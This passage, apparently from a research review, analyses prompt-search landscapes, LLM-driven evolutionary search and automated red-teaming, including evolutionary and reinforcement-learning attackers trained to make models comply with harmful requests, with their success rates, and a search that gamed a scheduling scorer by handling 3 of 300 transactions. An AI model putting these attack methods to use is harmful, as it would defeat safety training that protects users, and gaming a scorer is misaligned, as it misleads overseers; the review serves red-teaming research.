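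Hintze made two sets of prompts. For the first, Hintze took one sentence telling the model to pay attention to certain kinds of error and filled in every combination of the ten kinds, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 prompts that are in effect ten-bit strings. For the second, Hintze used novelty search, the method from the maze experiment, to produce 1,000 error-checking prompts with meanings as different as possible. The distance between two prompts was 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

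In the first set, autocorrelation fell smoothly as distance grew. In the second, it was low at short distances, peaked at about 0.3 and then fell. Hintze concludes that the first landscape is smooth and the second rugged, and that the way researchers generate prompts largely determines which kind they see.

The smooth curve is weaker evidence than it seems. The scale on Hintze's graph for the first set reaches only about 0.15, so even the most similar prompts had barely related scores. The scale for the second set reaches 0.6. Almost all prompts in the first set had an accuracy near 0.5, which a model would get by guessing, since about half the statements were correct. Guessing on 200 statements gives a standard deviation of about 0.035. Hintze's scores ran from roughly 0.40 to 0.65, so some differences between prompts were probably real, but noise may have hidden much of the relationship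 between similar prompts' scores.

Hintze then tested how much small changes could improve a bad prompt, running 100 random walks from each of the 50 worst prompts in each set. Each step moved to a random prompt within a fixed distance, whether or not it scored better, and Hintze recorded the best score found along the way. A walk ended after 50 steps, after ten steps without improvement, or when no other prompt was close enough.

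| Prompts | Average best score with small steps | Larger steps |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic | Rose from 0.458 to 0.61 with steps of up to 0.063 | Little further change |
| Novelty-driven | Stayed at about 0.086 | Reached 0.54, with the rise starting at about 0.4 to 0.5 |

Hintze takes this as confirmation that small edits work on the first landscape but leave a search trapped on the second. A simpler explanation for the second result is that the sampled prompts were too far apart. The closest two novelty-driven prompts were 0.102 apart, so a walk limited to smaller steps couldn't move. Many prompts may have had no neighbours until the limit was much higher, because novelty search is designed to spread them out. The test can't distinguish a rugged landscape from one with too few sampled points. Hintze would need to write and score close variants of each novelty-driven prompt to tell the two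 apart.

The improvement in the first set also doesn't require a smooth landscape. The best of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a walk that starts from one of the worst prompts will show a large gain in its best score even if neighbouring prompts' scores are unrelated. The study does show that one task, with the same model and judge, can produce very different autocorrelation curves depending on the prompts sampled.

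### Measuring only the prompts that did well

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, classed only one of the three landscapes they measured as smooth, although they describe the space of sensible prompts as "semantically smooth". They embedded the prompts from their optimization runs and calculated half the average squared difference between the scores of prompts a given distance apart. On a smooth landscape, this value is small for similar prompts and grows with distance until it levels off. They then fitted a curve in which the correlation between scores at distance d is e^(−d/a), so a larger a means a smoother landscape.

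| Task | Prompts | a | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning descriptions of financial formulas into code | 85 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Operating everyday apps | 58 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling financial terms | 96 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

These figures describe only successful prompts, because every prompt in the sample had at some point been one of the two best in its run. Suppose a prompt scores 0.80 and has ten neighbours, five scoring 0.79 and five scoring 0.40. If only the first five enter the sample, the landscape looks almost perfectly smooth, even though half of all small edits would cut the prompt's score to 0.40. The sample can also make the landscape look more rugged than it is. Prompts that have all done well differ less in quality, so noise accounts for more of the remaining differences in score. The fitted curve includes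 a term for noise, but that term is estimated from the same few prompts.

The correlation in this model always falls with distance and never goes below zero, so it couldn't have reproduced the peak at intermediate distance in Hintze's second set. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and neither can confirm the other.

Zhu and colleagues also compared three search methods, one of them a genetic algorithm. A different method won on each of the two rugged tasks, which they take as evidence that ruggedness alone doesn't determine the best method. They may be right, but the winner led the next method by only about two of 200 test questions (one percentage point) for the formulas and about one of 168 tasks (0.6 points) for the apps.

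### Many places to get stuck

*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) provides clearer evidence of local optima. Its system, PromptQuine, starts with a prompt that contains worked examples and tries to improve it by deleting tokens (words or parts of words) without reordering the rest. Each candidate is a bit string, with a 1 for every token it keeps.

They first used a hill climber that deletes one token at a time and keeps the change if accuracy improves. On one task, deciding whether a sentence is subjective, they repeated the climb with the tokens in different random orders. The runs ended at different prompts with widely varying accuracy, whereas on a landscape with a single peak they would all have reached the top.

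Part of this may come from the search rules, which let the climber delete tokens but never restore them, so a bad early deletion may be permanent. Some of the stopping points might not be local optima if restoring a token counted as a step.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that the landscape is deceptive, because accepting slightly worse prompts helped in early experiments. That shows only that the climber had to cross small dips, as in the Royal Road function with potholes. Their later results don't show a clear benefit from accepting worse prompts. Over six classification tasks, the climber that accepted small losses averaged 74.8%, compared with 75.3% for steepest ascent, which accepts none, and 77.5% for the genetic algorithm.

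Another of their experiments is evidence against strong deception. They generated 1,000 prompts by random deletion and 1,000 by evolution, and counted how many beat the hill climber's average. Evolution found far more, and its advantage grew as the original prompt got longer. If the score had mostly led away from good prompts, selecting by score should have done worse than random deletion.

They also report that a standard genetic algorithm converged prematurely, losing its variety. The best remedy they found was to let only new offspring compete for places in the population. A high score then can't keep a prompt in the population for many generations, which also limits the influence of prompts that scored well by luck.

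A landscape may also be flat at the top. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) could examine every prompt up to a length limit, because it studied small models that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. Many prompts near the best one were almost as good. That is harmless if any good prompt will do, but it makes the best one hard to identify from noisy scores.

### When the target refuses

Eliciting harmful output differs from these tasks in that the target usually refuses. If the judge gives every refusal the same score, as the StrongREJECT rubric does, refused prompts form a plateau. Shelar and Desell found that many of their evolved prompts scored low because of the target's safety training, and that these prompts diluted the search.

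*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures how often models refuse harmful requests and how consistently they do so. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, across four temperatures, which control how random the replies are. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 79% to 93% of replies were refusals, and 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across their 20 replies.

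These figures suggest a large flat area with a noisy edge. Within each model, requests answered more often tended to get less consistent labels. For a search that starts among refusals, the labels would therefore be noisiest just as it begins to succeed.

The noise varied by subject. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Shelar and Desell use, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright got clearly inconsistent labels, while none of the 15 involving self-harm did. Some of the label changes also came from the judge. Two judges labelling the same replies disagreed on about 11% of them. Larsen's requests were separate entries from standard benchmarks, without close variants, so the study doesn't show whether rewording a refused request usually leads to another refusal, which we would need to know to measure a plateau.

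Sampling more replies per prompt can turn part of a plateau into a slope. Suppose one prompt never works and another works 10% of the time. With one reply each, they look the same 90% of the time. With ten replies each, the second prompt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, which distinguishes it from the first.

Combining several requests into one score has a similar effect. Wang, Hu and Bing also used PromptQuine to search for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. Each request could only succeed or fail, but they scored each prompt by its success rate over 50 requests, which allows 51 different values. On two small open models, the success rate on new requests rose from about half with the unpruned prompts to between 93.8% and 99.8% with prompts selected by attack success. Because the unpruned prompts already worked so often, the search didn't start on a plateau.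 They didn't measure the landscape for this task.

### The luckiest prompt looks best

Noise also inflates the top score, because a search keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose it scores 100 prompts once each, all with a true average score of 0.40, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 100 normally distributed values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top prompt will appear to score about 0.65, which is 0.25 too high.

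The error also affects which prompts become parents. ToxSearch sets its threshold for elites at 70% of the best score. With a best score of 0.65, the threshold would be 0.455, and about 29 of the 100 equal prompts would pass it by luck. Selection can also miss small improvements. If one prompt's true score is 0.05 higher than another's and each gets one reply, the worse prompt scores higher about 36% of the time.

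Averaging 25 replies per prompt would reduce the standard deviation to 0.02 and the winner's error to 0.05. But for 100 prompts that takes 2,500 evaluations, more than the 2,000 in each of Shelar and Desell's runs comparing ways of forming species. Scoring only the leading prompts again and using the new scores takes fewer evaluations. This corrects the reported results, although it can't bring back good prompts that the search dropped after an unlucky reply.

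Zhu and colleagues measured how large this error can be in practice. They used SAGE to improve a mental-health chatbot's instructions over eight rounds. In each round, they tested up to three new versions on real users and adopted the best if it beat the current one. Together, the measured gains came to a 29.4% increase in users returning the next day. After a statistical correction for having picked the winners, the estimate fell to 13.2%. They compared only a few versions at a time, whereas an evolutionary search compares hundreds or thousands.

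### Maps of harmful replies

The maps by Munshi and colleagues, which sort prompts by indirectness and claimed authority, are the closest existing work to a landscape of harmful output. Plotted as surfaces, they look very different for the three main targets. Llama 3 8B's surface is high and nearly level, with a few narrow gaps. GPT-OSS-20B's has sharp peaks near 1 and deep valleys near 0. GPT-5 Mini's is flat at about 0.5.

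These maps show only the highest-scoring prompt found in each cell, so they leave out most of the prompts a search would encounter. They probably also overstate the scores. On Llama 3 8B, 15,000 prompts fell into 394 cells, or about 38 per cell. With the noise in the earlier example, the highest-scoring of 38 equally good prompts would score about 0.2 too high, though scores near 1 have less room to rise. Adjacent cells may also hold prompts on unrelated subjects, which no single edit would turn into each other.

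The scoring rule may explain the height of GPT-5 Mini's plateau. The settings give equal weight to the two judges' yes-or-no votes and to their probability estimates. If the scores were calculated this way, a reply that both judges consider safe can't score more than 0.5, whatever probabilities they give.

*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes a different test, in which small random changes are added to a prompt's embedding and a measure of loss is tracked. Averaged over 100 prompts, the loss was more sensitive to these changes for attacks than for ordinary prompts. This suggests such attacks occupy narrow peaks. But the attacks all came from one method that uses the model's internals, and a small change to an embedding may not correspond to any change in wording.

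No published study appears to have measured autocorrelation or fitness-distance correlation using the harmfulness of the reply as the fitness. Existing studies give good evidence that scores are noisy and refusals are common. Many local optima are also plausible, since they occur on harmless tasks. But these studies give no reliable estimate of how rugged the landscape of harmful replies is, and they can't establish whether it is deceptive, because none of them compared scores with the distance to a known worst failure.

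Researchers could measure ruggedness with existing tools. They might take 100 prompts from different stages of a search, including failures, make five edits of each with the search's own mutator, and collect 20 replies to each of the resulting 600 prompts. The total of 12,000 replies is six times as many as in one of Shelar and Desell's 2,000-evaluation runs. To look for deception, they could also measure each prompt's distance from the worst failure that human testers had found. A positive correlation between score and distance would suggest that scores lead the search away from that failure, though a worse one might lie elsewhere.

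## Language models as mutation operators

The shape of a prompt landscape also depends on the mutation operator. Evolutionary red-teaming mutates prompts with a language model rather than with random bit flips. Researchers have studied the difference mainly on harmless tasks, such as planning routes, writing programs and improving summarization prompts.

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman and Stanley, who devised novelty search, and four colleagues proposed using a language model to mutate programs. Researchers who evolved programs with random changes had to choose the programming language and the permitted changes carefully to give each change a reasonable chance of being useful. The language model had instead learned from programmers' past edits and their descriptions of them. *Satori-SWE* (2025) notes that random changes often break code, for example by leaving a variable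 undefined, while a language model can write a change that runs.

A language model can also replace a whole paragraph in one step, whereas a search that only flips bits may need billions of offspring to escape a five-bit trap. The wait for a change depends on how often the model writes it, and hardly on how many words it alters, so a small edit can be harder to reach than a full rewrite. If the model produces a useful rewrite once in 50 attempts, the search needs about 50 proposals to find it, but if the rate is once in a million, a run of 2,000 evaluations has only a 0.2% chance of producing it.

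### Rewrites that go in circles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times, each time rewriting the previous result. The texts settled into alternating between two groups of similar wordings instead of continuing to drift away from the original, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. For GPT-4o, paraphrases two rounds apart had an average similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical. The cycle persisted when the researchers varied the instructions at random or alternated between four models.

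An evolutionary search probably wouldn't cycle so regularly, because it keeps the highest-scoring paraphrase, while Wang and colleagues always kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. But ToxSearch also uses paraphrasing as one of its edits, and many paraphrases in a row may add much less variety than one would expect from their number.

Language models also tend to search close to the best candidate they have seen. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, gave three models 50 tries at minimizing unknown mathematical functions, showing them only their earlier guesses and the results. They compared the models with CMA-ES, a classical evolutionary algorithm that adapts the size and direction of its mutations. On functions with many good local minima, the models won about 82 of 100 comparisons. On problems based on physical systems, where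 the best solution was isolated, they lost about 60 of 100. On those problems, the models explored 22% of the search space, while CMA-ES explored 71%. Asking the models to act as Bayesian optimizers, which deliberately test uncertain regions, didn't stop them from searching near their best guess so far. The models were searching over numbers, so these results are only indirect evidence about how a model rewrites text.

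### A different landscape for each model

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, mapped searches in which six language models wrote programs for six tasks. They counted two programs as neighbours if a model had written one from the other. They describe the landscapes as rugged, with many local optima of similar fitness and no funnel (a broad slope leading to a single best region). On most of the route-planning and packing tasks, about 80% of programs scored in the best fifth of the range, but on an equation-fitting task 98% were far from the best.

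The maps include only programs that the search generated, so their local optima are uncertain. On one route-planning task, programs had an average of 2.2 to 4.8 neighbours, depending on the model. A family tree in which every program has one parent would give an average of almost exactly 2. A program that beats its few recorded neighbours may have many better neighbours that the model would generate if prompted again.

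The differences between models are more informative. With the same task and search method, some models produced dense clusters of related programs and others produced long, thin branches. Liu and colleagues don't report how much results vary by chance between runs, but the result fits the expectation that changing the mutator changes the landscape.

### Novelty and steady improvement

If language models tend to stay near familiar candidates, the more adventurous ones might be expected to search better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, tested this with 15 models on four families of tasks, with two tasks in each:

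- planning a short route through 30 or 60 cities
- writing prompts that make another model summarize dialogues or simplify text
- finding equations that fit data from oscillating systems
- writing rules for packing items into bins.

Each model ran twice on each task for 30 generations, always from the same starting population. The runs produced about 72,000 candidates. The researchers defined a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. For routes, the distance was the share of links between cities that the two routes did not have in common. For prompts, it was the difference in meaning, measured by comparing their embeddings. For equations and packing rules, it was the difference in what they did.

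Average novelty had almost no relationship with the final score. The rate of improving steps, meaning how often a run beat its own best score so far, predicted the final score well, explaining about twice as much of the variation as a model's ability to solve the task without evolution. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, averaged 43 out of 100 without evolution and 82 after it, the highest final average. GPT-4o started higher, at 53, but finished at 77.

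Some of this relationship is almost unavoidable, because all runs on a task began with the same population and a run could finish higher only by improving on it. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment that mixed models. They paired models of similar initial ability and had the one that improved on its parents less often write some of the offspring. As its share grew, results worsened steadily on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on prompt-writing. The researchers acknowledge that the two models may have differed in other ways.

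These findings don't contradict the maze experiment, because no search here selected for novelty. The researchers only compared how novel each model's candidates were. Novelty was associated with more improvements when a generation's candidates were close together, which suggests that the useful novelty was mostly variation on something that already worked. The final score also doesn't measure coverage, so a model could score well by refining one solution even if it found no other kind.

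### Stuck on one idea

A search can make many small improvements to an idea that will never lead to the best solution. *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls this a principle-level local optimum, where a principle is the design idea that a family of candidates shares. In the paper's molecule-design task, the principle is the core structure, which stays the same while the attached chemical groups change. A search can therefore keep producing new molecules without trying a new principle.

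They looked for three signs of this in each run:

1. The best result is well short of a solution that other people or searches have found.
2. The best candidates come from very few principles, by the effective number that Shelar and Desell used for topics.
3. The best score stops improving with at least 30% of the budget left.

Runs with all three signs count as strong evidence. Most runs that fall short of the known solution but show only one of the other two signs count as limited evidence. Of 161 runs on molecules, network monitoring and programs for graphics processors, 55.3% gave strong evidence and another 23.0% gave limited evidence. The often-quoted total of 78.3% therefore includes runs that had not clearly narrowed or that were still improving late in the budget.

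Ordinary measures of variety could miss the problem. With the four main models, the effective number of cores among the 50 best molecules fell from about 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6. A standard measure of molecular diversity fell only to between 0.46 and 0.59, which still suggests moderate variety.

Narrowing did no harm on two control tasks. The first used a network small enough for the researchers to check every solution, and the narrowed searches still finished within about 5% of the optimum on average. On the second, nearly all runs settled on one or two methods and still produced programs more than twice as fast as an expert's.

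The graphics-processor runs suggest how a search gets stuck. When the first program to use a new method was faster than the current best, the search went on to produce dozens more like it, but when the first program was slower, the search usually produced only a handful. The expert's method almost always started out slower than the current best. A good idea with a poor first version therefore gets a misleadingly low score, which resembles deception. However, Ran and colleagues found only an association between first scores and later effort.

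Falling short of a known solution may also reflect a model's limited ability. The reference molecule was the best from 100 earlier runs, so most single runs would miss it anyway. The proposed remedies help to separate the two explanations. One remedy is to add variety, which the researchers did in several ways on the molecule task:

| Source of extra variety | Average best score (reference 4.70) |
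|---|---|
| None | 4.03 |
| Some candidates written without parents | 4.05 |
| More random replies | 4.09 |
| Web search | 4.11 |
| Two models proposing together | 4.17 |
| Several models, one of them trained during the search | 4.29 |

The versions used different models, so small differences between rows mean little. Only four of the 65 runs with added variety scored above 4.6. Of those 65 runs, 53.8% still showed strong evidence of being stuck, compared with 57.5% of the 40 main runs.

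The other remedy was a hint that described the principle behind the reference solution without giving the solution. When the hint came after 40% of the budget, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average rose from 4.00 to 4.70 and Claude Sonnet 5's from 3.98 to 4.49, so lacking the idea had held those models back. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 didn't improve. Qwen3.5 did slightly worse even when it had the hint from the start, so it couldn't make good use of the idea.

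Such a hint also requires someone to already know the better idea. A general warning that the search may have settled too early doesn't require this, and it worked better on the graphics-processor tasks. When given at the start, the warning improved 28 of 48 runs and worsened 12, while naming the expert's strategy improved 14 of 46 and worsened 21.

### Repeated sampling as the baseline

A search may stop improving because the population has converged, or because the language model can't produce better candidates however varied the population is. Any claim about convergence therefore needs a comparison with independent sampling, which uses the same model to generate each candidate from scratch, without parents or selection, and keeps the best. No candidate affects the next, so variety can't shrink during the run, although the model's tendencies may keep it low throughout.

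Suppose an evolutionary search levels off at a score of 0.80. If independent sampling with the same amount of compute reaches 0.90, the model could produce a better solution that the evolutionary search missed. If sampling also levels off at 0.80, the limit may lie in the model or the task. If sampling reaches only 0.60, selection helped, though the search may still have missed something better. Researchers can make the same comparison for coverage by counting the kinds of solution each method finds. An idea that appears on average once in 1,000 independent samples has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 2,000, but a population that has converged on another idea may never produce it.

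*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares simple baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A version that showed the model some earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so some of these results could be luck. The problem setup often mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower scores are better, searching with the old formulation improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. A better mathematical formulation lowered every method's best result to 0.3482.

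Single runs can also rank evolutionary methods wrongly. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 steps per run. One task was the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve had the best average for a single run, but EvoX did best when each strategy could keep the best of its 40 runs. For all three strategies, the best of 40 scored 15% to 19% higher than the average single run. Most runs therefore stopped short of what the same method could reach, either because they were stuck or because 200 steps were too few.

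The researchers conclude that budget is often better used for more runs than for extra steps. However, one of their main examples is unreliable. AdaEvolve gained nothing after 40 steps on a scheduling task, but its best program scored about four times as high as any earlier result because it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Once a run has found such an exploit, no program that does the whole job can match its score.

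In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) then compared evolution with 8,000 independent samples per task on the same five tasks. Each evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a fresh sample, because the model must also read the current program and some earlier ones. With equal numbers of candidates, evolution therefore used about six times as many tokens. The table gives evolution's advantage over sampling across the three strategies, after the researchers removed the exploits they found.

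| Task | Same number of candidates | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data transfers | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling model requests | about 0% | about 0% |

Counting tokens reduced the average advantage only from about 9% to 7%. Removing exploits had a larger effect on the transaction task, where AdaEvolve scored five times as high as sampling before exploits were removed and only 2% higher afterwards. The comparison also somewhat favours sampling, because it stops at a budget where evolution was still improving and sampling had almost levelled off. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the mutator, evolution's average advantage on the three planning and scheduling tasks was 30%. Evolution usually beats sampling, but the margin depends heavily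 on the task and the model.

A search may also do well without a population. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) kept only the best program, asked a language model for up to 512 separate edits of it, and repeated the process. On circle packing, this slightly beat the published result of Google's much more complicated AlphaEvolve within 14 rounds. But on a problem about sums and differences of sets, it scored lower than AlphaEvolve, reaching 1.1095 against 1.1584. ShinkaEvolve also reached 1.1095 in the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, while independent sampling at the same cost reached 1.1237. Repeated editing may have kept both searches near the same local optimum, though one ShinkaEvolve run is too little evidence to establish this.

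### From programs to attack prompts

All these experiments concern optimization, prompt-writing or program search, and none measures how harmful a reply is. The findings about the mutators' tendencies are the most likely to extend to red-teaming, because red-teaming searches use the same kinds of model for similar rewrites. A safety-trained mutator might also avoid the rewrites that would expose a failure, and tests on harmless tasks couldn't reveal this.

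There is also good reason to expect searches for attacks to get stuck on one idea. Without a check on wording, Rainbow Teaming filled a grid with near-copies, and the collapsed ToxSearch population produced many paraphrases of a few prompts. To show that a search had reached a local optimum at the level of ideas, researchers would also need a way to sort attacks by the idea behind them and an example of a worse failure that the search had missed.

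The finding about novelty is harder to apply to red-teaming. It might hold for a search for the single worst reply, but the evidence for steady refinement was weakest on prompt-writing, the most similar task. The finding gives no reason to stop rewarding variety when the goal is coverage.

Independent sampling is as necessary a baseline for red-teaming as for program search, but evolution's advantage over it could be quite different in the two settings. Attack prompts are usually much shorter than programs, so evolving a prompt may take little more compute than sampling a fresh one. Judges' scores are also noisier than most program tests, so a fair comparison would score each method's best prompts again on new replies from the target model.

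## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning lose variety too

Evolutionary searches for attacks have tended to settle on a few ideas. If this happens because genetic algorithms copy and recombine candidates, a method that does neither should keep producing varied attacks. Reinforcement learning provides a test, because it trains a single attacker model and keeps no population.

### One model instead of a population

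A language model gives every possible prompt some probability of being written. To train one as an attacker, researchers have it write a batch of prompts. They send these to the target and use a judge to score the replies. The training algorithm then makes prompts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Other prompts become less likely, since the probabilities must add up to 1.

In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the attacker writes several prompts for the same harmful request. Each prompt's reward r is compared with the rest of its group:

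advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and 4 of 16 prompts succeed. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, even if the prompts are nearly identical. Within any such group, a prompt that succeeds in a new way gets the same advantage as one that succeeds in a familiar way.

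### Three runs with a reward for success alone

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) reported that attackers trained with GRPO settled on a narrow set of approaches. The reward also depended on how well each prompt followed a given strategy, which might itself have narrowed the attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) removed this complication by rewarding only success and letting the attacker choose its strategy.

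The attacker was Qwen2.5 14B, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each round updated the attacker twice, each time using 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests, and then updated the target once to teach it to refuse attacks that had just worked. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds, so the attacker had 24 updates per run.

After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 requests that were not used in training. The spread for a request is the average embedding distance between its prompts, and the retention measure is

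retention = total spread after training / total spread before training.

For example, if two requests had spreads of 0.20 and 0.30 before training and 0.15 each afterwards, retention would be 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Tava counted a run as having lost variety if the whole 95% interval for retention was below 0.75 and the attacks had also become more successful.

| Final check | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
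| Retention | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Retention among prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-try success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs met the criterion. The success rates are for the original target, before it learned to refuse anything. They generally rose as retention fell, although run 1's rate dropped from 92% to 85% over its last four rounds.

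Variety increased at first in two of the runs. Retention reached 1.41 after one update in run 1 and 1.66 after two updates in run 2, and it stayed above 1 for eight updates in run 1. In a shorter experiment, training would have appeared to make attacks more varied. The untrained attacker may have relied on a few kinds of attack, and the early updates may have disrupted that pattern before another kind became dominant. Automatic labels are consistent with this explanation: requests for the content in another format made up 65% of the untrained attackers' few successes but only 16% of the successes in the last three updates, while fictional or hypothetical framings rose from none to 63%.

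Part of the later fall in variety comes from prompts getting longer, because longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among prompts of similar length, the loss is smaller, at about 30%. These intervals all lie below 1 but extend above 0.75.

The decision to stop also depended on the data. Tava ended training partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the intervals for all three runs had fallen below 0.75. None of the checks after rounds 4 and 8 had met the criterion, and retention sometimes recovered. In run 1, it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the final intervals look more certain than they are, but it can't easily explain the whole decline, which continued with some reversals through most of each run.

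Retention also doesn't measure how many kinds of attack succeed. Runs 1 and 3 both ended with a retention of 0.63, but one family of strategies accounted for 79% of successes in run 1, while four families each accounted for at least 17% in run 3. Nobody labelled the strategies by hand.

Despite the narrowing, the trained attackers succeeded on all 26 requests in every run when given eight tries per request. A reward of 0 or 1 also can't show whether an attacker missed a worse failure. As with the collapsed ToxSearch population, the result is better evidence of lost coverage than of premature convergence in the classical sense. The attackers lost coverage of techniques rather than topics, which the researchers supplied.

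### One prompt that always works

The narrowing can go much further, even when the target doesn't change. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained an attacker against Google's Gemma 2B with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. It ended up writing almost the same prompt every time, so its roughly 1,000 successful attacks would have given a developer only one failure to fix. The prompt worked 98% of the time on Gemma 2B and 91% of the time on one other model, but never on the remaining nine they tried.

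### Adding randomness

A simple remedy is to reward the attacker for being less predictable. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this by adding a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. They also tried OPEFO, which rebalances updates to keep entropy steady.

| Training | Success rate | Word overlap between prompts (lower is more varied) | Average embedding distance |
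|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the prompts somewhat more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples, they found that the bonus had mostly changed the setting of the story around a request, not the underlying approach. A slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. High mutation rates cause a similar problem in genetic algorithms.

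### Rewarding novelty

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) instead rewarded prompts for differing in wording and meaning from all earlier prompts in the run, and added an entropy bonus. The novelty reward resembles novelty search with its archive, except that the attacker is also rewarded for toxic replies. On two models trained to follow instructions, the attacker found more effective prompts as well as more varied ones, so rewarding novelty seems to have helped it explore.

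Against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had extensive safety training, the method found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier labelled toxic. The classifier probably mislabelled some of them. In one published example, the model replied that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gave the reply a 94% probability of being toxic.

Lee and colleagues tested the same approach on Gemma 2B and got a success rate of 0%. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the attacker wrote no high-scoring prompts even during training, although Hong and colleagues had found 196 against the same model. The two studies used different classifiers, which may explain part of the difference. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty reward must be weighted carefully. If it is too large, the attacker can get more reward for unusual prompts than for successful ones.

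In an April 2026 study of a general-purpose attacker, Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for differing from a fixed set of attacks that the untrained model had written. In one setting, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on its training goals but more often on unfamiliar ones, and its successful attacks became more varied. In another setting, which had given the best results without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on its training goals.

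They couldn't explain the collapse and had too little computing power to investigate it. Every result came from a single run. They also gave the two rewards equal weight throughout, so other weights might have worked. Their measure of variety may also have contributed to the collapse. It compares each attack with the fixed set but not with the attacker's other attacks, so repeating one unusual prompt could earn the full reward.

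### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues changed the training goal instead of adding a bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so if one prompt earns 1.0 and another earns 0.9, the best policy is to write only the first. They trained the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. It would write these two prompts about 53% and 47% of the time.

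On Gemma 2B, the GFlowNet attacker alone succeeded 12% of the time. Lee and colleagues collected the high-scoring prompts from its training and retrained the original model on them, giving each prompt equal weight. The success rate rose to 85%, and the same attacker succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on the ten other models. Like an archive in evolutionary search, the saved prompts preserve attacks that a single model can stop writing after it finds them.

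*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a small Qwen model by testing 1,024 prompts from each and grouping the successful ones by meaning.

| Method | Success rate | Distinct groups of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with a curiosity reward | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
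| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

PPO's roughly 940 successes fell into three groups. Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary method, kept more variety than PPO but less than the best reinforcement learning method. The number of groups depends on how similar two prompts must be to be grouped together, but the gap between 3 and 134 groups is probably too large for that threshold to explain.

Sampling in proportion to reward also makes the search sensitive to small errors in the classifier's scores. The classifier scored some gibberish at 0.2 to 0.3, and when this score was the only reward, the GFlowNet attackers found no working attacks. If a million gibberish strings scored 0.2 and 1,000 working attacks scored 1, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would write gibberish 99.5% of the time. Kwon and colleagues avoided this by giving no reward to prompts that contained very improbable words.

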